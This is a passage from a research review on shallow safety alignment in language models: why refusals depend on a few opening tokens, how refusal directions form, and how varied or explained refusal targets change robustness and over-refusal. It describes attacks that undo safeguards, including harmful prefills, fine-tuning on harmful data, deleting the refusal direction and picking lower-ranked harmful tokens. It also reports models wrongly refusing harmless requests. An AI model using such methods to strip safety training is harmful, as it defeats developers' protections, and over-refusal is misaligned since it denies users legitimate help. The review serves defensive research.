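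This explains why the model learns little from the later words of a refusal, but not why it will continue a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write training examples don't write replies that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies, and if it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise. In both cases, the model gets hardly any practice at stopping a harmful answer partway.

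### A formal version of the argument

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn the gradient argument into a proof. They assume that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token once a reply is long enough. Formally, for every harmful prompt *x* with a paired response *y* (a refusal or a harmful answer), and every ε > 0, there is a position $t_c$ such that

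$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Their Proposition 2.1 adds the assumption that the scores respond to changes in the weights at a rate of at most *C*. It then bounds how sensitive the model's predictions at late positions are to its weights:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\big\|_F < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon} \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

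The bound holds at the start of training, when the weights are still those of the base model. It arises because softmax flattens out near certainty. If a token has a probability of 0.98 (ε = 0.02), small changes to the scores barely alter the prediction, and the bound is 0.2*C*. The bound applies to harmful answers as well as refusals, which may also explain why training on refusals leaves harmful continuations almost unchanged.

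Proposition 2.2 applies the bound to the objectives of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and states that for both, the dominant contributions to the first gradient come from positions up to $t_c$. A further theorem shows that late positions stay close to the base model over many training steps, provided the steps are small enough to limit how far the weights can move in total. Lyu and colleagues assume that the early positions learn to refuse.

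The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the model is nearly certain of each token after the first few. When the researchers measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They accept that this supports only a "soft" version of the assumption. With ε = 0.5 the bound is *C* itself, which guarantees no reduction. The simple arithmetic still predicts that training pushes about half as hard on a token with probability 0.5 as on one with probability 0.01.

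NEST's gradient comparison also fits this account poorly. The loss on its fixed refusal averaged 6.74 per token, or about 67 in total if the sentence had ten tokens. Two opening words could produce that much loss only if the model had given each a probability far below one in a trillion, so the later words must have been improbable too. Different sentences or prompt formats may explain the discrepancy, but later words are evidently not always easy to predict.

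### Weak signals and settled outcomes

Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that the model has little left to learn from the later words. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, think instead that the model still has something to learn at later positions, but that the training signal there is too weak for it to finish learning. An early token feeds into every later prediction, so the weights that process it receive gradients from many terms of the loss. A late token affects few other terms and depends on a longer context, which in their view dilutes its gradient.

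"Base-favored" tokens, which the base model rates as more probable than the chat model does, are used to find where training is unfinished. Replies to harmful requests contained about 45 of these tokens per position at the start and 35 from the fifteenth position on, compared with 30 and 25 in replies to harmless requests. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

The number of base-favored tokens is a doubtful measure of incomplete learning. Whenever training makes some tokens more likely, it must make others less likely, and those are base-favored by definition. The count was also highest at the start of the reply, where training had changed the model most.

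Bach and colleagues' intervention is better evidence that safety training also affects later positions. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favored more, in proportion to the gap between the two models. When a reply already had a harmful opening, the rate of harmful completions fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most benchmark scores barely moved. If safety training had left no trace at later positions, there would have been no difference between the models to amplify there. The divergence between them did fall along the reply, from about 1.8 to about 0.5, but it didn't reach zero. Bach and colleagues then built the penalty into training. In their main tests with harmful openings, the attack success rate fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

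Reinforcement learning has no target text, so it needs an explanation of its own. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that penalises the expected harm of a model's replies, and shows that the gradient splits into one term per position:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

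Here $h_t$ is the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first *t* tokens. A position matters only if the choice of token there changes that expectation. After "I'm sorry, but I", the reply will almost certainly be harmless whether the next word is "can't" or "won't", so the covariance is close to zero. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which tokens no longer affect harm, and proves that positions beyond it receive no gradient. In real replies, later tokens usually still have some effect, but a second result shows that the gradient shrinks as a position's influence on harm shrinks.

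### How the same arithmetic undoes safety training

After safety training, the start of a harmful answer is improbable, so fine-tuning the model on harmful examples produces the largest losses and gradients on the first few tokens, and those predictions change first. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat this way, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six training steps.

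This suggested that protecting the opening might preserve refusals. Their protective objective multiplies the usual gradient for each token by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before the new training and $\pi_\theta$ is the model now. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as a token becomes more probable than it used to be. Suppose its probability has risen tenfold. With β = 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is 0.02 and learning has almost stopped. With β = 0.1, which they used after the fifth token, it is still 0.89.

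The harmful rates after further training were:

| Further training data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, protected | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The models learned the harmless tasks nearly as well with the constraint as without it, except that Llama's maths accuracy was 37.4% with it and 41.7% without. The method suits a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through a service it controls, because someone who has the weights can use the ordinary objective instead. It leaves the alignment as shallow as before, and its success is further evidence that most of the safety behaviour depends on a handful of tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) develops the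 idea by selecting words instead of positions, choosing the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the safe model and its base.

### How the first token forms a refusal direction

The first token's gradient also acts on the network's internal activations. Let *h* again be the last layer's activation, here just before the reply begins, and let *W* hold the output head's token vectors. If the refusal starts with token *r*, the gradient of the first-token loss with respect to *h* is

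$$\nabla_h L = W(p - e_r) = Wp - w_r$$

where *p* is the model's current prediction, $e_r$ has a 1 in the place of *r* and zeros elsewhere, and $w_r$ is the vector for *r*. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards $w_r$ and away from the average of the words the model had expected. If every refusal in the data begins with "I", then $w_r$ is the same for every harmful prompt. The pushes add up along one shared direction, whereas the replies to harmless prompts begin in many ways and produce no such common shift.

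Researchers find the refusal direction by subtracting one average from another:

$$\rho = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each μ is the mean activation over a set of prompts. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that deleting this single direction from a chat model's activations largely stops it from refusing but leaves most of its other abilities intact. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) argues that one direction is enough because of the first-token gradients.

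Training changes a model's activations indirectly, by changing its weights. To measure this effect, Labunets applied one tiny training step to OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, for each of 60 prompts, using only the first token of the target, and recorded how the activations moved. They moved along the refusal direction when the targets were refusals, and the opposite way when the targets were harmful answers or random English words. Across seven datasets, the main axis of movement in a middle layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.02 between two random directions.

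However, the steps started from a finished chat model, which may use its refusal direction for any new refusal because the direction already exists. The experiment therefore doesn't show directly how the direction first arose. Earlier versions of the same model provide a little evidence. Deleting the direction had almost no effect in the base model, because that model hardly refused anything. Deletion reduced refusals after supervised fine-tuning, and reduced them much more after the later training stages.

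The prompts, as well as the target text, affect how concentrated the gradient is. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the share of the gradient that lay in a few leading directions on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The share was 0.29 for harmless prompts with their normal helpful replies and 0.57 for the same prompts paired with refusals. It was higher still for harmful prompts with the same refusals.

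The concentration has a side effect on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Chen and colleagues derived a condition under which a training step on harmful examples makes the model more likely to refuse such a request. The condition held for 70% to 84% of the requests they tested on three models.

Other kinds of refusal may depend on opening words in a similar way. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a late-layer direction in Qwen3-1.7B that separates admissions of ignorance from wrong answers. The top-ranked tokens for this direction are forms of "as", followed by "there", which are common openings for such admissions. Whether this direction is the same as the one for safety refusals is untested.

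### Stable rank and more varied first words

If one shared direction makes refusals easy to remove, refusals that begin in different ways might be harder to remove. To measure how spread out a set of vectors is, Labunets stacks them as the rows of a matrix *M* and computes the stable rank:

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

The numerator is the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries. The denominator is the squared spectral norm, where the spectral norm is the most the matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. A stable rank of 1 means that all the rows lie along a single line.

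Take four refusals, with one row for each and one column for each possible first word, "I" or "Sorry":

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

All three matrices have a squared Frobenius norm of 4. Their squared spectral norms equal the number of times the most common first word appears, which is 4, 3 and 2 respectively. Dividing 4 by these counts gives stable ranks of 1, 1.33 and 2. *B* and *C* both have an ordinary rank of 2, although *B* is much more lopsided.

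The stable rank of such a matrix is one divided by the share of the most common first word. In Qi and colleagues' test, at least 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals began with "I", so their stable rank was at most 1.04. Alternating between "I cannot" and "I apologize" doesn't raise it, because both begin with "I".

Labunets first tested the effect of varying the first word without training the model, by pairing 80 harmful prompts with refusals that used between 1 and 16 different first words. Using more first words raised the stable rank of the gradients. The increase soon levelled off in the last layer, but the stable rank was about twice as high in a middle layer, where removing the refusal direction does the most damage.

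In a second experiment, Labunets did train the model, teaching it to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals in each version's training data began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different words, in equal proportions, and the versions were compared once each refused about 60% of the questions. With more first words, the activations had a higher stable rank, and deleting the refusal direction reduced refusals by less. Because the prompts and refusal rates were matched, this is fairly good evidence that the wording of the target text affects how the model represents refusal.

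Labunets nevertheless thinks variety alone is unlikely to be a complete defence. The experiments removed only one direction, and an attacker could remove several. They tested only one small model, in English, against one kind of attack. Variety in the data may also fail to carry over to the model's own refusals, which remained much more uniform when Labunets selected prompts whose recorded refusals had many different openings.

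### Training refusals to start later

Qi and colleagues' other remedy gives the model the practice it lacks. They wrote 256 examples in which a refusal follows directly after part of a harmful answer. In half of the training cases the refusal came at the very start as usual, and in the other half it came after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text. They mixed these examples with ordinary instructions and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further. The success rates of several tests that defeat refusals changed as follows:

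| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general abilities hardly changed, and it now kept diverging from the base model much further into harmful answers. But its safety held up only slightly better when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmless data, and training on harmful data still broke it. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also report mixed results from "deep" variants in their NEST experiments.

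In later tests, the protection weakened as the harmful opening got longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, gave models harmful openings of up to thousands of tokens and measured how often they then refused. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B with this deeper training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the model without it almost never refused. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The deeper training was also easy to undo, as 50 steps of ordinary instruction training cut the Gemma version's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

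Young's analysis offers one way to think about the fading. In it, a penalty for failing to return to a refusal raises the log-odds of recovering by a fixed amount beyond the harm horizon. If a base model would recover 1% of the time, adding 3 to the log-odds raises this to about 17%. If the penalty shrinks by 2% with every token, it adds only 0.4 after 100 tokens, and the model recovers about 1.5% of the time. A penalty that doesn't shrink avoids this, but it moves the model further from its base at every position, which may weaken its other abilities.

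Depth is also not the only thing that matters. Lyu and colleagues tested replies that begin as proper refusals and then turn harmful partway through. They compared three ways of training Llama-2-7B-Chat further, and measured how often the model carried on with harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens:

| Further training | Passage at the start | Passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3%, 84.3% | 76.6%, 85.8% |
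| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8%, 20.9% | 18.4%, 34.3% |
| Refusals after harmful text inside a refusal | 6.5%, 21.2% | 2.7%, 5.9% |

Training on harmful openings helped only partly when the harmful text came in the middle of a refusal. The model seems to have learned to recover better from situations like those in its training than from others. Even the last method let through about a fifth of the longer harmful openings.

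Even when a model recovers from a harmful opening, the harmful continuation remains available. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines models trained with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. After a harmful opening, these models give refusal words the highest probability, but the paper reports that harmful words remain among the highest-ranked alternatives. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can choose one of those words instead of the refusal.

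The size of the gradients may explain why ordinary training leaves harmful words ranked high after a harmful opening. If a refusal word has a probability of 0.97 at that point and a harmful word 0.01, the gradient raises the refusal word's score by 0.03 and lowers the harmful word's by 0.01, in relative terms. Training has therefore almost stopped, although the harmful word may still rank second. The paper's remedy limits the model's attention to the harmful opening, and it improved the average score on a harmfulness benchmark by a factor of up to 4.7 in this kind of test.

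*ShallowDefend* (2026) relies less on the refusal's position. It trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation before it commits to a reply. The divergence that training causes is then spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens of a refusal.

A short marker precedes each of a chat model's replies. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues insert it again partway through a reply, which often prompts the model to refuse without any change to its weights. A probe on the activations at the marker worked better, stopping nearly 100% of harmful replies at every depth they tested, up to 2,500 tokens. It kept working after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, so the activations still distinguished harmful text from harmless text long after the model had stopped refusing. The method can let a few harmful words through before it intervenes,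 and it protects only systems whose operator controls how the model runs.

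## Varied wording, explanations and the model's own phrasing as targets

A safety reply often combines a stock sentence that declines the request with an explanation of what is wrong with it. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on each part separately and on both together. They found that the stock sentence causes many false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Models trained only on the explanations made far fewer of these mistakes and were nearly as safe.

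### Taking refusals apart

The experiment used the base versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 1,024 general instructions with helpful answers, taken from the public Alpaca dataset, and on 256 harmful requests with safe replies. The requests were the same in every version of the data. A larger language model edited the replies for each version, keeping the original wording where it could.

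The table shows how many of XSTest's harmless but risky-sounding prompts each model then answered:

| Safe replies in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and explanation | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Refusal sentence alone | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| Explanation alone | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and explanation | 44% | 55% | 51% | 54% |
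| One of 15 refusal sentences, and explanation | 55% | 63% | 44% | 43% |

Training on the explanation without the refusal sentence raised the share of answers by 24 to 32 percentage points. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on both parts refused, while the one trained on explanations alone gave instructions.

The length of the replies doesn't account for this. Kim and Kim cut the explanations down to their first sentence, which made them about as long as the refusal sentences (98 characters against 89). Models trained on these short explanations still answered 69% to 74% of the prompts. More safety data didn't help the models trained on explanations. With 2,048 safety examples instead of 256, the Llama model trained on explanations alone still answered 70% of the prompts, while the one trained on refusal sentences alone answered 16%.

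The position of the refusal sentence in the training replies also affects how often the model answers. Llama answered 39% of the prompts when the sentence came first, 58% when it came in the middle and 60% when it came last. This fits the evidence that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins.

The explanations worked better when they named the requested action. Kim and Kim compared explanations that began with statements like "Counterfeiting money is illegal" with generic ones about "this kind of behavior". Llama answered 80% of the prompts after training on the specific explanations and 66% after training on the generic ones. The gap was 12 to 14 points for the other three models.

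The pattern appeared even without fine-tuning, when the researchers put a few example conversations in the prompt of a base Llama model. The model answered 81% of the XSTest prompts when the safety examples contained only explanations, and 52% when they also contained refusal sentences. Large gradients can't explain this effect, since no gradients were involved, though they may help explain why stock refusals are easy to overwrite. The base model seems to have learned in pretraining that a speaker who has just declined one request is likely to decline the next.

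### A greeting that works like a refusal

Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the explanations cut the share of prompts that Llama answered from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase contains no hint of refusal. That is a drop of 27 points, compared with 32 for the refusal sentence. On Mistral, the greeting lowered the share by 20 points and the refusal sentence by 26. The corresponding drops were 17 and 24 points on Gemma, and 11 and 28 on Qwen.

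A likely reason is that only the safety replies opened with the greeting, so it came to mark a request as dangerous. It resembles the special token, also meaningless in itself, that Xhonneux and colleagues trained a model to produce before harmful content. Once the model has written the greeting, its training makes a warning more likely to follow. In an example from Kim and Kim, a user asked about a cracked pipe. The model trained with the greeting thanked the user, described plumbing as potentially dangerous and recommended a plumber. The model trained on explanations alone described how to apply epoxy putty.

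Without a shared opening, a safety reply has to begin with something about the request itself. The entropy of the model's first-token prediction shows the difference:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, and the exponential of *H*, like perplexity, can be read as a number of choices. On harmful prompts, Llama's average entropy was 0.04 after training on both parts and 1.11 after training on explanations alone, or about 1.0 and 3.0 choices. The averages were 0.25 and 0.84 on harmless prompts that sound risky, and much closer on ordinary instructions, at 0.62 and 0.76.

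Replacing the original refusal sentences with 15 phrasings recovered half of Llama's lost answers but none of Gemma's. It also made Mistral less safe, raising the share of AdvBench's harmful requests it complied with from 1% to 10%. This suggests that the wording of a refusal has some effect beyond its repetition, since varying the sentence should otherwise have solved the problem. But the test did not eliminate repetition, because each phrasing still appeared about 17 times in the training data, always in reply to a harmful request. A test with 15 different greetings would have shown more clearly how much of the effect is due to repetition.

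Kim and Kim then tied the refusal sentence to single words. They chose five keywords and trained five versions of each model. In each version, the refusal sentence appeared only in replies to requests containing one of the keywords, which was about 51 of the 256. All the other safety replies were explanations alone. They tested each version on 50 harmless prompts per keyword, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo. The table gives the share that Llama answered, with the third column averaged over the four versions that tied the sentence to some other keyword:

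| Keyword in the prompt | No refusal sentences | Sentence tied to another keyword | Sentence tied to this keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

Every keyword had its lowest score in the version that tied the refusal sentence to it, so the sentence does become linked to particular words. The results for "money" are less convincing because Llama answered fewer of those prompts whichever keyword the sentence was tied to, and tying it to "money" itself made a difference of only 6 points, or three prompts out of 50.

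The researchers also tested which words in a harmless prompt most affected the model's first-token prediction. They blanked out one word at a time in 79 XSTest prompts and classified the influential words by hand. After training on explanations alone, the influential words carried the meaning of the request in 78 of the prompts. After training on both parts, they did so in only 7, and in 48 the main influence was a risky-sounding word. The stock sentence therefore seems to make the model rely more on surface features when it judges a request, as well as changing how it phrases its answer.

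### What leaving out the refusal sentence costs

On AdvBench, Llama complied with 2% of harmful requests whether or not its training replies contained the refusal sentence. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests, leaving the sentence out raised compliance from 2% to 6% on Llama and from 0% to 6% on Mistral, but hardly changed it on Gemma and Qwen. Explanations that named the requested action brought compliance to 8% on Mistral. These differences are only a handful of answers, and they shrank when the researchers used GPT-5.1 as the judge. Llama then complied with 2% of the requests without the refusal sentence and 0% with it, and Mistral complied with none in either case.

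Prompts built to get around safety training showed no cost. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that each model complied with across four jailbreak benchmarks:

| Safe replies in the training data | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence alone | 25% | 27% | 16% | 15% |
| Explanation alone | 20% | 15% | 13% | 15% |
| Refusal sentence and explanation | 21% | 16% | 14% | 16% |

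For Llama and Mistral, training on the refusal sentence alone produced the least safe models. They refused many more harmless prompts than the models trained on explanations and were easier to jailbreak.

The effect on other abilities was mixed. Qwen scored 69% on school maths after training on explanations alone and 76% after training on both parts, while Gemma scored higher with explanations alone (65%) than with both parts (59%). Kim and Kim found no consistent advantage for any version across six benchmarks.

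### Putting the reasoning before the refusal

If a refusal does less damage late in a reply, developers could put an assessment of the request before the refusal sentence. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Think Before Refusal* with 15 base models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each on 1,800 general instructions and 200 harmful requests. In one version, the reply to a harmful request was a standard refusal. In the others, a short reflection on the request came before the same refusal.

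The reflections reduced false refusals. Llama-2-70B answered 64% of XSTest's harmless prompts when its training data had no reflections, and 96% when it included reflections written by GPT-4. Its safety scores barely changed. Every safety reply still contained the standard refusal, so repeating a sentence seems to do little harm as long as the model assesses the request first.

Simply asking for reasoning gives less consistent results. When Si and colleagues prompted existing chat models to reflect before answering, Llama-2-7B answered 94% of harmless prompts, up from 84%, and Google's first Gemma 7B answered 68%, up from 52%. Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts for their own models and found no consistent improvement. Their models had learned from replies that began with a refusal or went straight to an explanation, so they had not been trained to assess a request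 first.

### Longer refusals and the refusal direction

Placing other text before a refusal also makes it harder to remove by deleting the refusal direction. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained three chat models on "extended refusals", each of which begins with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines, then gives ethical reasons. The training data contained 4,289 of these and 5,711 ordinary instructions. The researchers then deleted the refusal direction and measured how many of 550 harmful questions the models still refused:

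| Model | Original: before, after deletion | Extended refusals: before, after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0%, 20.7% | 100.0%, 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 93.1%, 15.1% | 100.0%, 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 93.8%, 13.6% | 100.0%, 96.7% |

Deletion also damaged the models' other abilities more after this training. Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and about a tenth of its answers became incoherent. The original model lost less than a point and stayed fully coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that extended refusals spread the safety signal over many directions and tie it more closely to the rest of the network.

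The results fit that account and Labunets's finding that varied first words weaken the effect of deleting the direction. But the table compares the new models with the original chat models, which had not received the additional training on thousands of refusals, so more refusal training of any kind might have made a difference.

The timing of the refusal may matter too. The researchers looked for the direction in the activations at the end of the prompt. A model that opens with a neutral overview doesn't have to begin refusing at that point, so the direction they deleted may not have been the one that later produced the refusal. Refusal could then still depend on a single direction, but one that appears later in the reply.

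The paper also measures the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and the results only partly support the theory. After deletion, this distance was larger in both extended-refusal Qwen models than in the original ones, as the theory predicts. For Llama it was smaller (61 compared with 83), even though the extended-refusal model refused 92.7% of the questions and the original only 20.7%. This distance alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model refuses.

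### Comparing training objectives

The experiments so far changed the target text and kept the same kind of training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three kinds on base models: ordinary supervised training, supervised training on replies that reason about the request first, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). ORPO uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Its loss is

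$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(x, y^+) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+ \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

where *P* is a reply's typical probability per token, σ is again the logistic function and λ sets the weight of the comparison. Suppose the preferred reply has a *P* of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. The odds are 0.25 and 1, and the second term is 1.61λ. If training swaps the two probabilities, the term falls to 0.22λ. Unlike ordinary supervised training, ORPO therefore pushes down the harmful answer directly.

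The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer on two benchmarks, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | With reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
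| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | With reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | With reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Ordinary supervised training produced the most false refusals on every model. ORPO was the safest overall, and supervised training with reasoning produced the fewest false refusals on Gemma and Qwen. However, the comparison isolates the effect of the training objective less well than the paper suggests, because the training data also differed. The two supervised versions trained on 20,000 prompts, most of them from Alpaca, while ORPO trained on 11,179 prompts with paired replies from BeaverTails. The researchers also counted false refusals by searching for set phrases, so a vague reply that avoided those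 phrases would count as an answer.

Training with reasoning appears to change how refusal works internally, based on the models' activations. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary supervised training and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after ordinary supervised training or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning. This may partly reflect timing, since a model that reasons first does not have to settle on a refusal by the end of the prompt.

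### The harmless half of the training data

Zhang and colleagues found false refusal rates of 9% to 10% on XSTest with both fixed and request-specific targets. The difference between targets was much larger for Kim and Kim's Llama, whose rate by the same measure was 61% with refusal sentences and explanations, and 29% with explanations alone.

The harmless examples are probably an important reason. Zhang and colleagues took their harmless examples from BeaverTails, which was also the source of the harmful requests for this model. Harmless and harmful prompts from one collection are likely to share topics and vocabulary, so a model can't separate them by detecting alarming words. Alpaca, by contrast, consists mostly of everyday tasks. If nearly every training prompt that mentions killing or stealing gets a refusal, those words reliably predict a refusal, and the model can fit the training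 data with little use of the rest of the request.

Other experiments show the same pattern. These are the false refusal rates on XSTest after training on conventional refusals:

| Experiment | Model | Source of harmless examples | Safety examples | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 20% | 61% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 20% | 60% |
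| Si and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | Alpaca | 10% | 36% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 10% | 9% |

The experiments also differ in other ways. After safety training, Zhang and colleagues' models still gave harmful answers to more than a third of AdvBench requests, while Kim and Kim's Llama complied with about 2%. A model that refuses less often in general is likely to produce fewer false refusals. Zhang and colleagues also drew their refusals from a list of different strings and didn't attach explanations to them.

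The studies also judged replies differently. Kim and Kim's judge counted any reply containing a disclaimer as a refusal, even if a full answer followed, which penalises models trained to begin with an apology. On the Llama model trained on explanations alone, this strict judge counted 71% of replies as answers, a looser one counted 81%, and human reviewers counted 74%. This difference could explain part of the gap between the studies, but not most of it. Repeating Kim and Kim's experiment with harmless examples from BeaverTails would be a direct test.

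*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that the harmless examples matter. The researchers wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone raised its refusal rate on the manipulative requests from 9% to 85%, but also raised false refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%. The researchers then wrote pairs of prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. Adding harmless prompts of this kind to the training data cut false refusals on new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful prompts in those pairs fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

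A stock phrase may also do less damage if it appears with harmless requests. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a reasoning model on R1-ACT, a dataset in which a set formula states whether each request is harmful. After training on all 959 examples, which include both verdicts, the model answered 81.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 43.8% after training on only 10 examples, all with harmful requests. The two datasets differ greatly in size, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result fits the explanation that the greeting in Kim and Kim's experiment caused refusals because it appeared only in safety replies.

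### Targets in the model's own phrasing

A developer can also have the model write its own target text. This extends the idea behind NEST, whose targets came from a related chat model.

López-Ávila and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write its own refusals by instructing it to refuse. Training on these refusals raised the false refusal rate to 74%, so using the model's own phrasing does not prevent false refusals if the training data contains only refusals.

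Using the model's own words for the *harmless* answers did help. The researchers first added harmless prompts with answers from an outside source, then used almost the same prompts with answers that Qwen3-8B had written and a checking model had approved. False refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, although unsafe answers to harmful requests became slightly more common. Because the new answers had also passed a check, the experiment can't separate the effect of the model's own phrasing from that of better quality control.

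The source of the harmless answers might matter because of how the researchers trained on them. They penalised the model for drifting from the original model's predictions at each position in the text, rather than teaching it to copy the answers. The choice of answers therefore determines where the model has to stay the same. Using the model's own answers protects its predictions in text it is likely to write, rather than in outside text it might never write. This probably matters more for a model like Qwen3-8B that reasons at length before replying.

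Xie and colleagues kept the safety data the same and changed only how it was expressed. They asked the reasoning model s1.1-7B to put existing safety examples into its own words, discarded failed attempts, and trained the model on the result. Before safety training it scored an average of 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks. Afterwards it scored as follows:

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, own wording |
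|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

The model kept far more of its reasoning ability when it was trained on its own wording, and was only slightly less safe. In another test with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% with no examples rephrased to 66.4% with all of them rephrased.

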